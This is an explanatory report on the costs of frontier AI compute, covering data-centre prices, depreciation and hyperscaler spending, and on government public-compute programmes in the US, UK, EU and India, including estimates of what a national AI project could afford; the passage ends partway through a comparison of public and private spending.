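# Public compute and state control of AI: who can pay for frontier AI and what concentrated compute means for power

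## What compute is and what frontier AI costs

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Analysts measure it in chips, arithmetic operations or the electric power the chips draw. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, together with the work of building them. These models need so many specialised chips that one large data centre can cost more than $30 billion, and a few American companies pay for most of the construction. Governments have begun to ask whether they could pay for such systems themselves. People also disagree about how much power the owners of so much compute, private or public, would have over everyone else.

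Developers use compute to train models and to run them. In training, software repeatedly adjusts a model's billions of numerical parameters until it predicts text or completes tasks well. Running the model, for paying users or for the developer's own research, is called inference. The two overlap in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which the model generates many attempts at a task and software adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Generating those attempts is inference, and it accounts for most of the computing in that stage.

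### From electricity to a finished model

The physical chain behind an AI model starts with electricity and ends with a file of parameters, and different companies usually own the stages in between. Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, called graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium. These companies leave the manufacturing to others. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI.

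The main buyers of finished chips are the hyperscalers, the companies that own data centres on the largest scale, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta. Their AI sites can cover hundreds or thousands of acres. Fortune (2026) described racks of GPUs that stand on concrete slabs because they are too heavy for the raised floors of older data centres. It also described giant cooling towers outside, which chill the water that carries off the heat.

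AI developers come last in the chain. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known independent developers, rent most of their compute from cloud companies, while Google and Meta own most of theirs, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that tracks the industry through company filings, satellite images and permits. Developers also rent compute to rivals. xAI, which develops the Grok models and is now part of SpaceX, built a data centre called Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of its successor to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

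Sometimes an AI developer owns neither the chips it uses nor the buildings that house them. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes such an arrangement for one of Anthropic's expansions. A company that exists only for this transaction borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five other project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to construct buildings with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. They lease the buildings to a cloud firm, Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic.

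### H100-equivalents and gigawatts

To add up chips of different power, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a GPU that Nvidia launched in 2022. The conversion uses each chip's peak rate of calculation, so performance on a real job may differ. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Because installation takes months, perhaps 12 to 16 million of those were running.

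Companies usually state the size of a data centre in watts. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Stanford HAI put the power capacity of all AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, comparable to New York state's peak demand.

The computing power that a gigawatt of electricity supports grows with each generation of chips. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 100,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is about 500,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt in 2023 and about 900,000 in 2025. Comparing national plans in gigawatts alone can therefore mislead, because an older or less efficient site may have half the computing power of another site with the same electricity supply.

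### The price of a gigawatt

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in the United States costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning it.

The estimate comes from a stylised model of a site that a hyperscaler owns, fills with Nvidia's GB200 servers and connects to the public grid. The gigawatt refers to the capacity of the computing equipment; cooling and other overheads add 14% to the power that the site draws. Epoch AI assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity on average and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives an electricity bill of about $590 million a year. This is small compared with the price of the servers, so a country with cheap power would save only a few per cent of the total.

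Other estimates are close. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. Amazon used its own Trainium chips instead of Nvidia's, which may partly explain the lower cost. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey study of national AI capability, puts the cost of a gigawatt site at about $40 billion.

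A range of $32 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt therefore fits the hardware of 2025 and early 2026. Companies that sell the equipment give higher figures for the next generation. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles servers, expects sites with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the figure at up to $50 billion, according to The Information. The newer chips also do more computing per watt, so each unit of computing may still cost less even if a gigawatt costs more.

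### Depreciation

Depreciation is the yearly loss of an asset's value, which accountants calculate by spreading its price over its useful life. It is the largest running cost of AI data centres, though it is not a cash payment. Alphabet depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years and its data centres over seven to 40, according to company results reported in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went into the shorter-lived category.

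Nobody knows how long AI chips will last, and their lifespan greatly affects the yearly cost of a data center. In Epoch AI's model, a gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over time. That rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts only three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven. Doubling the price of electricity would add only about $0.6 billion a year.

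Owners usually replace chips because better ones are available. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a buyer who waits three years gets about 2.2 times as much computing for the same money. In the first months of 2026, however, demand ran so far ahead of supply that hourly GPU rental prices rose by about 30%, and owners of older chips could charge more for them. Depreciating chips over six years looks defensible while the shortage lasts, but old chips could lose their value much sooner if supply catches up.

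A buyer of AI chips can fall behind the frontier long before the chips wear out, because others keep buying. The computing power of the AI chips that manufacturers sell each quarter has doubled every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The computing capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*; as of November 2026, the largest was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If that pace held, a site that set the record today would have about a tenth of the leader's computing power in two years, even if all its chips still worked. Buildings and power connections keep their value for longer, and an owner can refit them with new servers, but the servers are the expensive part. A government or company that makes one very large purchase therefore stays near the frontier for a year or two,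 then has to decide whether to buy again.

### What the largest companies spend

The hyperscalers buy again every year, in growing amounts. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on lasting assets such as chips and buildings rather than on running costs. At the end of October 2026, the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex for the year, according to Fitzgerald's tally of their quarterly statements. In January they had planned a little over $640 billion.

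| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

*Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) gives the same October figures for Amazon and Microsoft. Microsoft had trimmed its plan from $175 billion in July because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity. Its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply.

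At $38 billion each, the whole sum would build about 19 one-gigawatt sites. The real number is lower, partly because Amazon's capex also covers its retail business. Its cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter. Axios noted in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that some of the money goes to the upkeep of existing systems and to leases and power contracts for capacity that will open later. Epoch AI estimates that investment in data centres, computing hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom.

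### One run, one cluster, one year

In public debate, people often confuse the price of training one model, the price of the cluster of chips that trains it, and a developer's annual spending on compute. These costs differ by factors of ten.

To estimate the cost of a training run, analysts start from the number of arithmetic operations it needed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

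cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves in practice. The figure 3,600 converts seconds into hours. An H100 has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second. The largest training run for which Epoch AI lists an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, training Grok 4 on H100s would have taken about 400 million chip-hours and cost about $800 million. Both inputs are guesses within the ranges that Denain and Wu apply to two Chinese developers. The lowest utilisation and highest price in those ranges would raise the cost to $2.8 billion.

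The costliest known training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026. Those figures include energy and a share of the hardware's price, but not salaries. Woodward and Rogoyski also put single training programmes of 2026 in the hundreds of millions, and cite projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The newest models may already have cost more than any of these figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or training times for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*.

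A cluster costs more than a training run because it can be used for other work after the run ends. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs requires $3 billion to $5 billion of capital and 130 to 180 megawatts of power, by Woodward and Rogoyski's figures. The capital figure is consistent with Fortune's price of $25,000 to $40,000 per GPU. If the chips were H100s, the cluster would take about five and a half months to provide the 400 million chip-hours in the example above. The largest sites now have several times as many chips.

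A leading developer's yearly bill is even larger. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI reports that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, a yearly rate of close to $40 billion. In all of 2023 it spent $433 million. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple what it spent the year before, according to Epoch AI. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion of Anthropic's computing commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026.

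Part of the gap between the cost of a training run and a year's spending on compute is inference for customers. Much of the rest is research that never reaches the public. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went into the final training runs of models it released. The remainder paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and other research. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, put about 23% and 12% of their research compute into final runs, so the pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI.

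A government that starts late and learns from the leaders which ideas work might skip many of the experiments and reach a similar model for a fraction of the cost. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's is not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. A government that wants to lead would also have to pay for the experiments. A budget of $800 million, which would cover one run by the estimate above, is about 2% of what Anthropic now spends on compute in a year.

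Paying for compute and controlling it are separate matters, and companies already separate them in their own arrangements. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers for its own customers, and OpenAI takes a share of the revenue without operating the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing power to Anthropic while selling models that compete with Claude. A government can also restrict access to models without owning a data centre. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed an export licence requirement on Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

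Who can afford frontier AI, and keep affording it as the chips age, depends on budgets, chips and electricity. Control over what the systems do, and for whom, also depends on contracts, law and people who know how to run the systems. A government could buy a computing cluster, for example, and still need a private company's engineers to train models on it.

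## What public compute means and what it provides

Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns, pays for or allocates for purposes it has chosen. It ranges from supercomputers in national laboratories to vouchers for commercial cloud services. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) defines it more loosely as any scheme that uses government funds to give particular groups access to compute. Davies and Vipra wrote the paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. Other groups ask for more than government funding. The Mozilla Foundation wants public AI to create open, shared resources and to serve people whom the market neglects, and the think tank Common Wealth wants the public to own AI itself.

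Who owns the machines, who pays for them and who decides how to use them are separate questions. A government can own a building full of chips and let a company decide how to use most of them. It can also choose who uses machines that someone else owns.

### Owning, paying and deciding

The simplest case of public compute is a state-owned supercomputer at a university. One example is Sunrise, an AI supercomputer for fusion research that is under construction in Britain. The energy department pays for it, the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns it and the University of Cambridge operates it, according to ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition*. Its funding, ownership and operation are all public, but the government, not the university, chose its purpose.

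Donated research credits are harder to classify. A cloud company gives researchers credits to use its machines, so the government owns nothing and may pay nothing. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) relies partly on such gifts for its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers and teachers access to compute. Microsoft, Nvidia and others contribute credits and other resources (Nagar and Eaves, 2025, *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*). These credits are public compute because a public programme decides who gets them. If a company chose the researchers itself, it would be making an ordinary donation. The programme has the credits only for as long as the companies keep giving them.

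Governments can also lower the price of renting private chips. Chinese cities offer AI start-ups vouchers that cut their computing costs by 40% to 50%, and India planned $600 million in subsidies for GPUs, according to *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (Davies and Vipra, 2024). The chips remain privately owned, and users usually pay part of the bill. The subsidised computing time is public compute if the government restricts it to users or purposes it has selected. India, for instance, forbids users to resell it. A tax break for anyone who builds a data centre doesn't count as public compute, because the government has no say in how the machines are used.

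The last hard case is a partly public data centre that sells or gives up much of its capacity. Lux, an AI supercomputer that opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee in November 2026, is the first of two machines in a $1 billion deal between the US Department of Energy and the chip maker AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). AMD paid part of the cost. About half of the machine's hours go to government research and the rest to AMD, according to The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* (2026).

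Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, plans a centre with 100,000 GPUs on its own grounds and expects private investors to put up at least $6 billion in the first 18 months (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). It has asked companies and universities whether they would reserve capacity or help pay for the centre. Only the share that the government allocates is public compute. If private customers reserved 80% of the capacity, the public share would be equivalent to 20,000 GPUs, and the rest would be a commercial data centre on public land. Until contracts settle who gets the computing time, the total number of chips in such a project is therefore a poor guide to how much public compute it will provide.

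### The American programmes

Officials quote budgets at different stages, so the figures are hard to compare. A president or minister may announce a sum that the legislature never approves. An agency may commit money through a contract or grant, and the recipient may then take years to spend it.

The Genesis Mission, launched by President Trump in November 2025, is the largest American public compute programme. The Department of Energy leads it, and it aims to speed up science with AI, supercomputers and quantum computing. By November 2026 about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had pledged $2.5 billion in compute, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

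Much of the $5 billion will go to things other than compute. The NSF's share includes more than $400 million for 20 test beds and $100 million for preparing datasets, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department expected to commit a little over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027.

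FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* reports that the White House requested $1.2 billion for the Energy Department to set up several AI supercomputers. Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would provide at most $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices. Until Congress agrees on a budget, the department is funded by a temporary extension of the previous year's budget, which expires on December 11.

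Researchers have received smaller amounts. The department announced $320 million in December 2025 for a science cloud, AI models and related projects, and then invited research teams to compete for $293 million. In October 2026 it awarded $159 million to 12 larger projects, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* (2026). More than 5,000 proposals had led to 297 projects by the end of the first year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026). Universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four.

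NAIRR is older and smaller. It has supported more than 800 research projects since January 2024, with help from more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. The programme judges researchers' proposals on merit. Nagar and Eaves estimate that it had 3.77 exaflops of computing power in 2025, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, and equate this to roughly 5,000 H100s. At the H100's top rated speed, the same computing power would equal about 3,800.

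A federal task force estimated that a full version of NAIRR would cost $2.6 billion over six years, according to the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. Congress has not made NAIRR permanent in law, though a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026. In September the NSF set up an operations centre under the San Diego Supercomputer Center to turn the pilot into a lasting program.

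The NSF has also announced $100 million for up to 10 regional AI hubs. NSF money will mainly pay for coordination, staff training and teaching, while states, universities, philanthropists and companies supply the machines. Meanwhile, the White House proposed cutting the agency's total budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*).

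California's plan, CalCompute, is at an earlier stage. State senator Scott Wiener first proposed this public cluster for researchers and start-ups in an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The proposal returned the next year in a second bill, SB 53. Nagar and Eaves found in August 2025 that SB 53 only created a body to study the idea and set no budget, size or access rules. Hyperdimensional had objected to the first version, arguing that states would bid against one another for scarce chips and that few of them have experience running such machines.

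### Britain, the European Union and India

Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. They serve academics, companies and public bodies, though access depends mainly on research merit. The government has since pledged more than £1 billion to make the resource 20 times as large by 2030 (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). Such pledges can fall through. The present government and its predecessor have disputed whether money was ever set aside for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

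In June 2026 the UK government added £750 million for a national AI supercomputer that should open in 2030. Of this, £400 million is for chips, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*. That would buy about 14,000 to 22,000 GPUs today at the price Fortune reported, $25,000 to $40,000 each. The real number will differ because prices will change by 2030 and the government has promised £150 million of the chip money to new designs from start-ups and British firms.

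The European Union shares supercomputers among its members through a body called EuroHPC, which has about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. The EU and the participating states each pay half. Researchers apply for free computing time, and companies can also take part if they agree to publish their results. EuroHPC reserves 50% of capacity for researchers based in the EU, and member states allocate the rest.

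The EU's newer AI factories combine supercomputers with training and support for start-ups and industry. In 2025, the EU planned to have 15 by 2026, with nine new machines. One of these is HammerHAI in Stuttgart. HPE, which is building it, priced it at €55 million ($64.8 million) in March 2026. Even if all of that were spent on chips, it would buy no more than about 2,600 GPUs at the prices Fortune gives. The EU has also proposed much larger sites, called gigafactories, which would depend partly on private investors.

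India's IndiaAI Mission instead offers researchers, students and entrepreneurs an online marketplace for cloud computing, so the government can widen access without building every data centre itself. Nagar and Eaves judged in 2025 that the programme was still at an early stage.

The table sets some of these machines beside the cluster in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, according to Nvidia.

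| Machine or programme | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot | About 5,000 H100-equivalents (2025 estimate) | Running |
| Lux, Oak Ridge | More than 4,000 AMD MI355X | Running; about half the hours go to AMD |
| Equinox, Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Announced in 2025 for delivery in 2026 |
| Planned national centre, Argonne | 100,000 GPUs | Seeking private finance |
| UK national AI supercomputer | Chip budget equal to 14,000–22,000 GPUs at 2026 prices | Planned for 2030 |
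| HammerHAI, Stuttgart | At most about 2,600 GPUs, judging by its price | Announced in 2026 |
| OpenAI's cluster in Abilene | More than 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Running |

Chips from different makers differ in speed. Lux can perform 20 exaflops in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026). If it runs half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, as such chips usually do, Lux is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s, and the government's half to about 5,000. Together, NAIRR and the government's half of Lux provide roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 170 times as much at the end of 2025.

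Public machines look stronger on the TOP500, the usual ranking of supercomputers, but it measures the high-precision arithmetic that physical simulations need, and AI models mostly use low-precision arithmetic. US government laboratories own three of the four fastest machines on the November 2026 list. Lux came only 14th, with about a sixth of the score of Frontier, an older Oak Ridge machine that scientists use for climate simulations and other work. Hyperdimensional argued in 2024 that Frontier lacks the hardware to train the largest AI models efficiently.

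### Why governments might pay

Nagar and Eaves base their argument on the economic idea of a public good. Nobody can be kept from using a public good, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. Scientific knowledge is the standard example. A university that finds a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in AI models cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it earns little from the discovery and needs grants to keep working. AI research now also needs chips that most universities can't afford. Markets will therefore fund less of this research than society would want.

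Hyperdimensional applies a similar argument to AI safety. The leading companies have reasons to keep their findings secret, so the public may not learn how their models work or how well anyone can control them. Outside researchers could help, but in early 2024 Stanford University had only several hundred H100s, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year.

The argument is convincing for open research, but it covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. Compute is not a public good, because when one researcher uses an hour on a GPU, nobody else can use that hour. Only the published results are free for everyone to use, so the argument supports free compute for people who publish, but gives little reason to subsidise a start-up that keeps its results private. It also doesn't show that the government should own the machines, since a grant for cloud computing could pay for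 the same experiment.

The case for ownership depends more on price. Hyperdimensional says that renting from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft costs significantly more than owning in the long run. That is plausible if researchers keep the machine busy all year. But an idle chip loses value about as fast as a busy one, so a university that needs compute only occasionally may do better to rent.

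Supporters also hope that public compute will increase competition by letting small companies and universities build things that only the largest firms can build now. Others want governments to rely less on private companies. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research centre, argued in 2024 that the US government should build its own data centres and AI models, so that officials would not depend on a contractor whose owner might disagree with them, and would know enough to judge what companies offered to sell them.

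These two aims conflict. A government may give most of its compute to one strong company to create a national champion, but to promote competition it would spread the compute among many weak ones. Independence is also hard to achieve. A public data centre full of Nvidia chips ends the government's dependence on the cloud companies but not on Nvidia or TSMC, and a voucher for a commercial cloud leaves it dependent on the cloud companies as well.

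### Staff, shutdowns and suppliers

Glenn Lockwood, who works in AI infrastructure and was once a contractor in government supercomputing, wrote *A critique of the call for public AI* as an angry reply to the Vanderbilt proposal. He considers staff the biggest obstacle. The best AI engineers can earn more in industry than the US president does, and he doubts that many would accept less money to work in a slower organisation. A government could raise its pay, but he thinks it would also have to offer a clear mission and a workplace that rewards its best people.

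Lockwood also thinks it is too expensive for a government to train frontier models in parallel with companies, and he prefers partnership. The Energy Department and the NSF have for decades paid outside organisations to run national laboratories and build supercomputers. Anyone, including a government, can also help develop open-source AI software such as PyTorch.

His last objection is that a data centre full of GPUs might stand idle if Congress fails to pass a budget and parts of the government shut down. If a $6 billion centre like the one at Argonne lost its value evenly over six years, each idle week would waste about $19 million.

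Lockwood is persuasive about an American government laboratory that would compete with OpenAI or Google, but his points apply less to programmes like NAIRR, where universities bring their own researchers and the government mainly supplies machine time. These programmes still need staff, and the NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. Lockwood prefers partnerships, but companies that supply the machines, money and engineers can influence what a partnership does.

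Davies and Vipra use the term "value capture" for the problem of private companies getting most of the benefit from compute that the public pays for. Companies can gain by using public machines or by commercialising the research that others do on them. They can also gain as suppliers, because a few firms sell most of the hardware and cloud services that public programmes need.

Eleven companies have promised the Genesis Mission's consortium $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. As part of its contribution, Nvidia will also train scientists to use its chips and software, according to Lilly (2026) in *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race*. Large research teams needed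 a private partner to apply for the mission's $293 million in grants. Teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, but the government may use them.

None of this proves that the public gets a bad deal. Public orders are also small compared with what the hyperscalers spend, so they don't strengthen the big suppliers much. The greater risk is probably that scientists who learn on one company's software, and write years of code for it, will find it hard to switch to another's.

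Davies and Vipra suggest that governments keep suppliers from shaping the strategy, attach conditions to access, give users data and technical help as well as chips, and act directly against market concentration. Some programmes already do a little of this. EuroHPC asks companies to publish, and Britain has promised to buy chips from new designers. Few governments ask for a share of the company or its profits in return for compute.

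### Which purposes need frontier scale

Most researchers and start-ups need small clusters of GPUs for development work, according to the officials and experts whom Davies and Vipra interviewed. Many of these users lack software, technical support and skills more than they lack chips. They also want a machine when they need it, without bidding for time on a large shared system.

Much of the Genesis Mission's science is of this kind. Researchers are using Lux to plan fusion power plants, design 3D-printed alloys and forecast river flows weeks to years ahead. Their models are specialised, and they can do a lot with a few thousand chips. Britain has gone further in this direction. UKRI, its main research funder, is putting £60 million into two laboratories, one for open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware and another for ways of training AI without huge central data centres.

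Much safety research can also be done without a frontier cluster. Researchers can use open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters, to study how models represent ideas or to test new methods of controlling them. They may miss behaviour that appears only in the largest systems. To study that behaviour, they need access to a frontier model, which its developer could grant without anyone building another.

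Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, accepts that the agency will not be able to afford the most powerful computing. She wants researchers to have the next level down, close enough to the frontier that a promising idea can move up to it. But the largest data centres are growing so fast that, without new chips, a public machine would soon fall too far behind.

A government needs frontier-scale compute to train a general-purpose model as good as the best private ones. It may need as many chips to run a model for all its officials and citizens, depending on how much they use it. An open-weight model might be good enough for that purpose. The planned Argonne centre would have about as many GPUs as the cluster that trained GPT-6 Astra. But its managers intend to divide it among universities, medical centres and paying partners, and a frontier training run could occupy most of the machine for months.

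## Whether a government could pay for frontier AI

Affording frontier AI could mean buying one large cluster, keeping up with the leading developers year after year, or outspending private industry. A one-gigawatt site has a one-time cost of about $38 billion, while the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026 and more in 2027. The United States could pay for any of the three if Congress put AI ahead of most other priorities. A country such as Britain or Japan could buy the site, but it could not keep up with the leading developers for long without spending more on AI than on defence.

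### An Apollo programme for AI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, estimates how much computing such a programme could buy but does not recommend one. It assumes that the US government starts the project, pools the private sector's compute and spends as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme did at its peak, and that political support holds throughout.

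Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak at 0.4% of GDP, or about $122 billion a year in the 2025 economy, and the Apollo-era peak for all of NASA at 0.8%, or $244 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts Apollo alone at 0.4%. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion in fiscal year 1966, which would make NASA's whole budget about 0.6% of GDP. Berg and Ho's upper budget is therefore somewhat generous.

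Apollo looks much smaller in inflation-adjusted dollars than as a share of GDP. Its spending peaked at roughly $42 billion a year, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, and that amount would buy little more than one gigawatt site today. The American economy has grown so much since then that 0.4% of GDP is now about $130 billion. Berg and Ho use the share of GDP, which is the better guide to what a country could afford.

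They calculate the size of the largest possible training run like this:

operations = 0.8 × yearly budget × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × operations per second per dollar × seconds × utilisation × 2

The 0.8 is the share of the budget spent on hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with computing power per dollar rising 30% a year. An H100 provides about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second per dollar, which implies a price of about $45,000. The run lasts 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The final 2 accounts for switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed. With $244 billion a year, the result is about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, on hardware equal to about 17 million H100s.

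Berg and Ho also make an estimate from Nvidia's sales. They value the AI hardware in the United States in 2025 at about $99 billion and project further spending of about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 the total would be 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. That looks too high, because at the utilisation and arithmetic of the first calculation, 27 million H100-equivalents would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Their headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is more reasonable. It is about 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, and on the first calculation alone, the United States would be about two years ahead of the trend at the time.

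Assuming that chips become 50% more cost-effective each year, instead of 30%, would raise the total by only about a fifth. Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, according to Epoch AI, which works out at nearly 50% a year. Time could be a bigger problem, because a government can't remove all the delays by spending more. Developers run many smaller experiments before they risk a very large run, and Berg and Ho suggest that this work is part of the reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

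### Checking the electricity

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, about the capacity of the world's largest nuclear plant. Later figures from Epoch AI suggest they would need about 30 gigawatts, based on OpenAI's ratio of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents to 1.9 gigawatts. Berg and Ho assume that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, and two years of such gains would reduce the requirement to about 15 gigawatts.

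The difference seems to come from how the paper treats utilisation. It starts with a server that holds eight H100s and draws 10,200 watts, then adds 10% for cooling and other overheads. For 27 million chips that makes 38 gigawatts, or about 19 after two years of efficiency gains. Multiplying by the 40% utilisation gives 7.7 gigawatts, close to the paper's answer. But a chip running at 40% of its peak arithmetic speed draws more than 40% of its full power, because it also spends energy moving data and waiting for it.

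A 15-gigawatt project would need about half the power that Stanford counted for all the world's AI data centres. It would also need more than the 8.8 gigawatts of new American gas-fired capacity that Berg and Ho thought sufficient. A shortage of electricity could therefore delay a project even if Congress fully funded it.

The spending part of the estimate is better supported. Spending $244 billion a year for three years comes to $732 billion, enough to buy about 19 gigawatts at $38 billion per gigawatt. At OpenAI's ratio, 19 gigawatts supports about 17 million H100-equivalents, the same number that Berg and Ho's first calculation implies.

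### Adding compute or redirecting it

Berg and Ho imagined a national effort with a budget of $244 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capex, according to Fitzgerald. Their planned capex for the year equals about 2.3% of American GDP, which the International Monetary Fund put at $32.38 trillion in April 2026, according to the financial news site Upstox. That is nearly three times the share of GDP that Berg and Ho give for NASA and more than five times the share that the Congressional Research Service gives for Apollo.

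Part of this capital spending pays for Amazon's warehouses and for data centres abroad, so the comparison is slightly exaggerated. But even Epoch AI's narrower figure of 1.4% of GDP, which covers computing infrastructure within the United States, is well above the figure for either historical programme.

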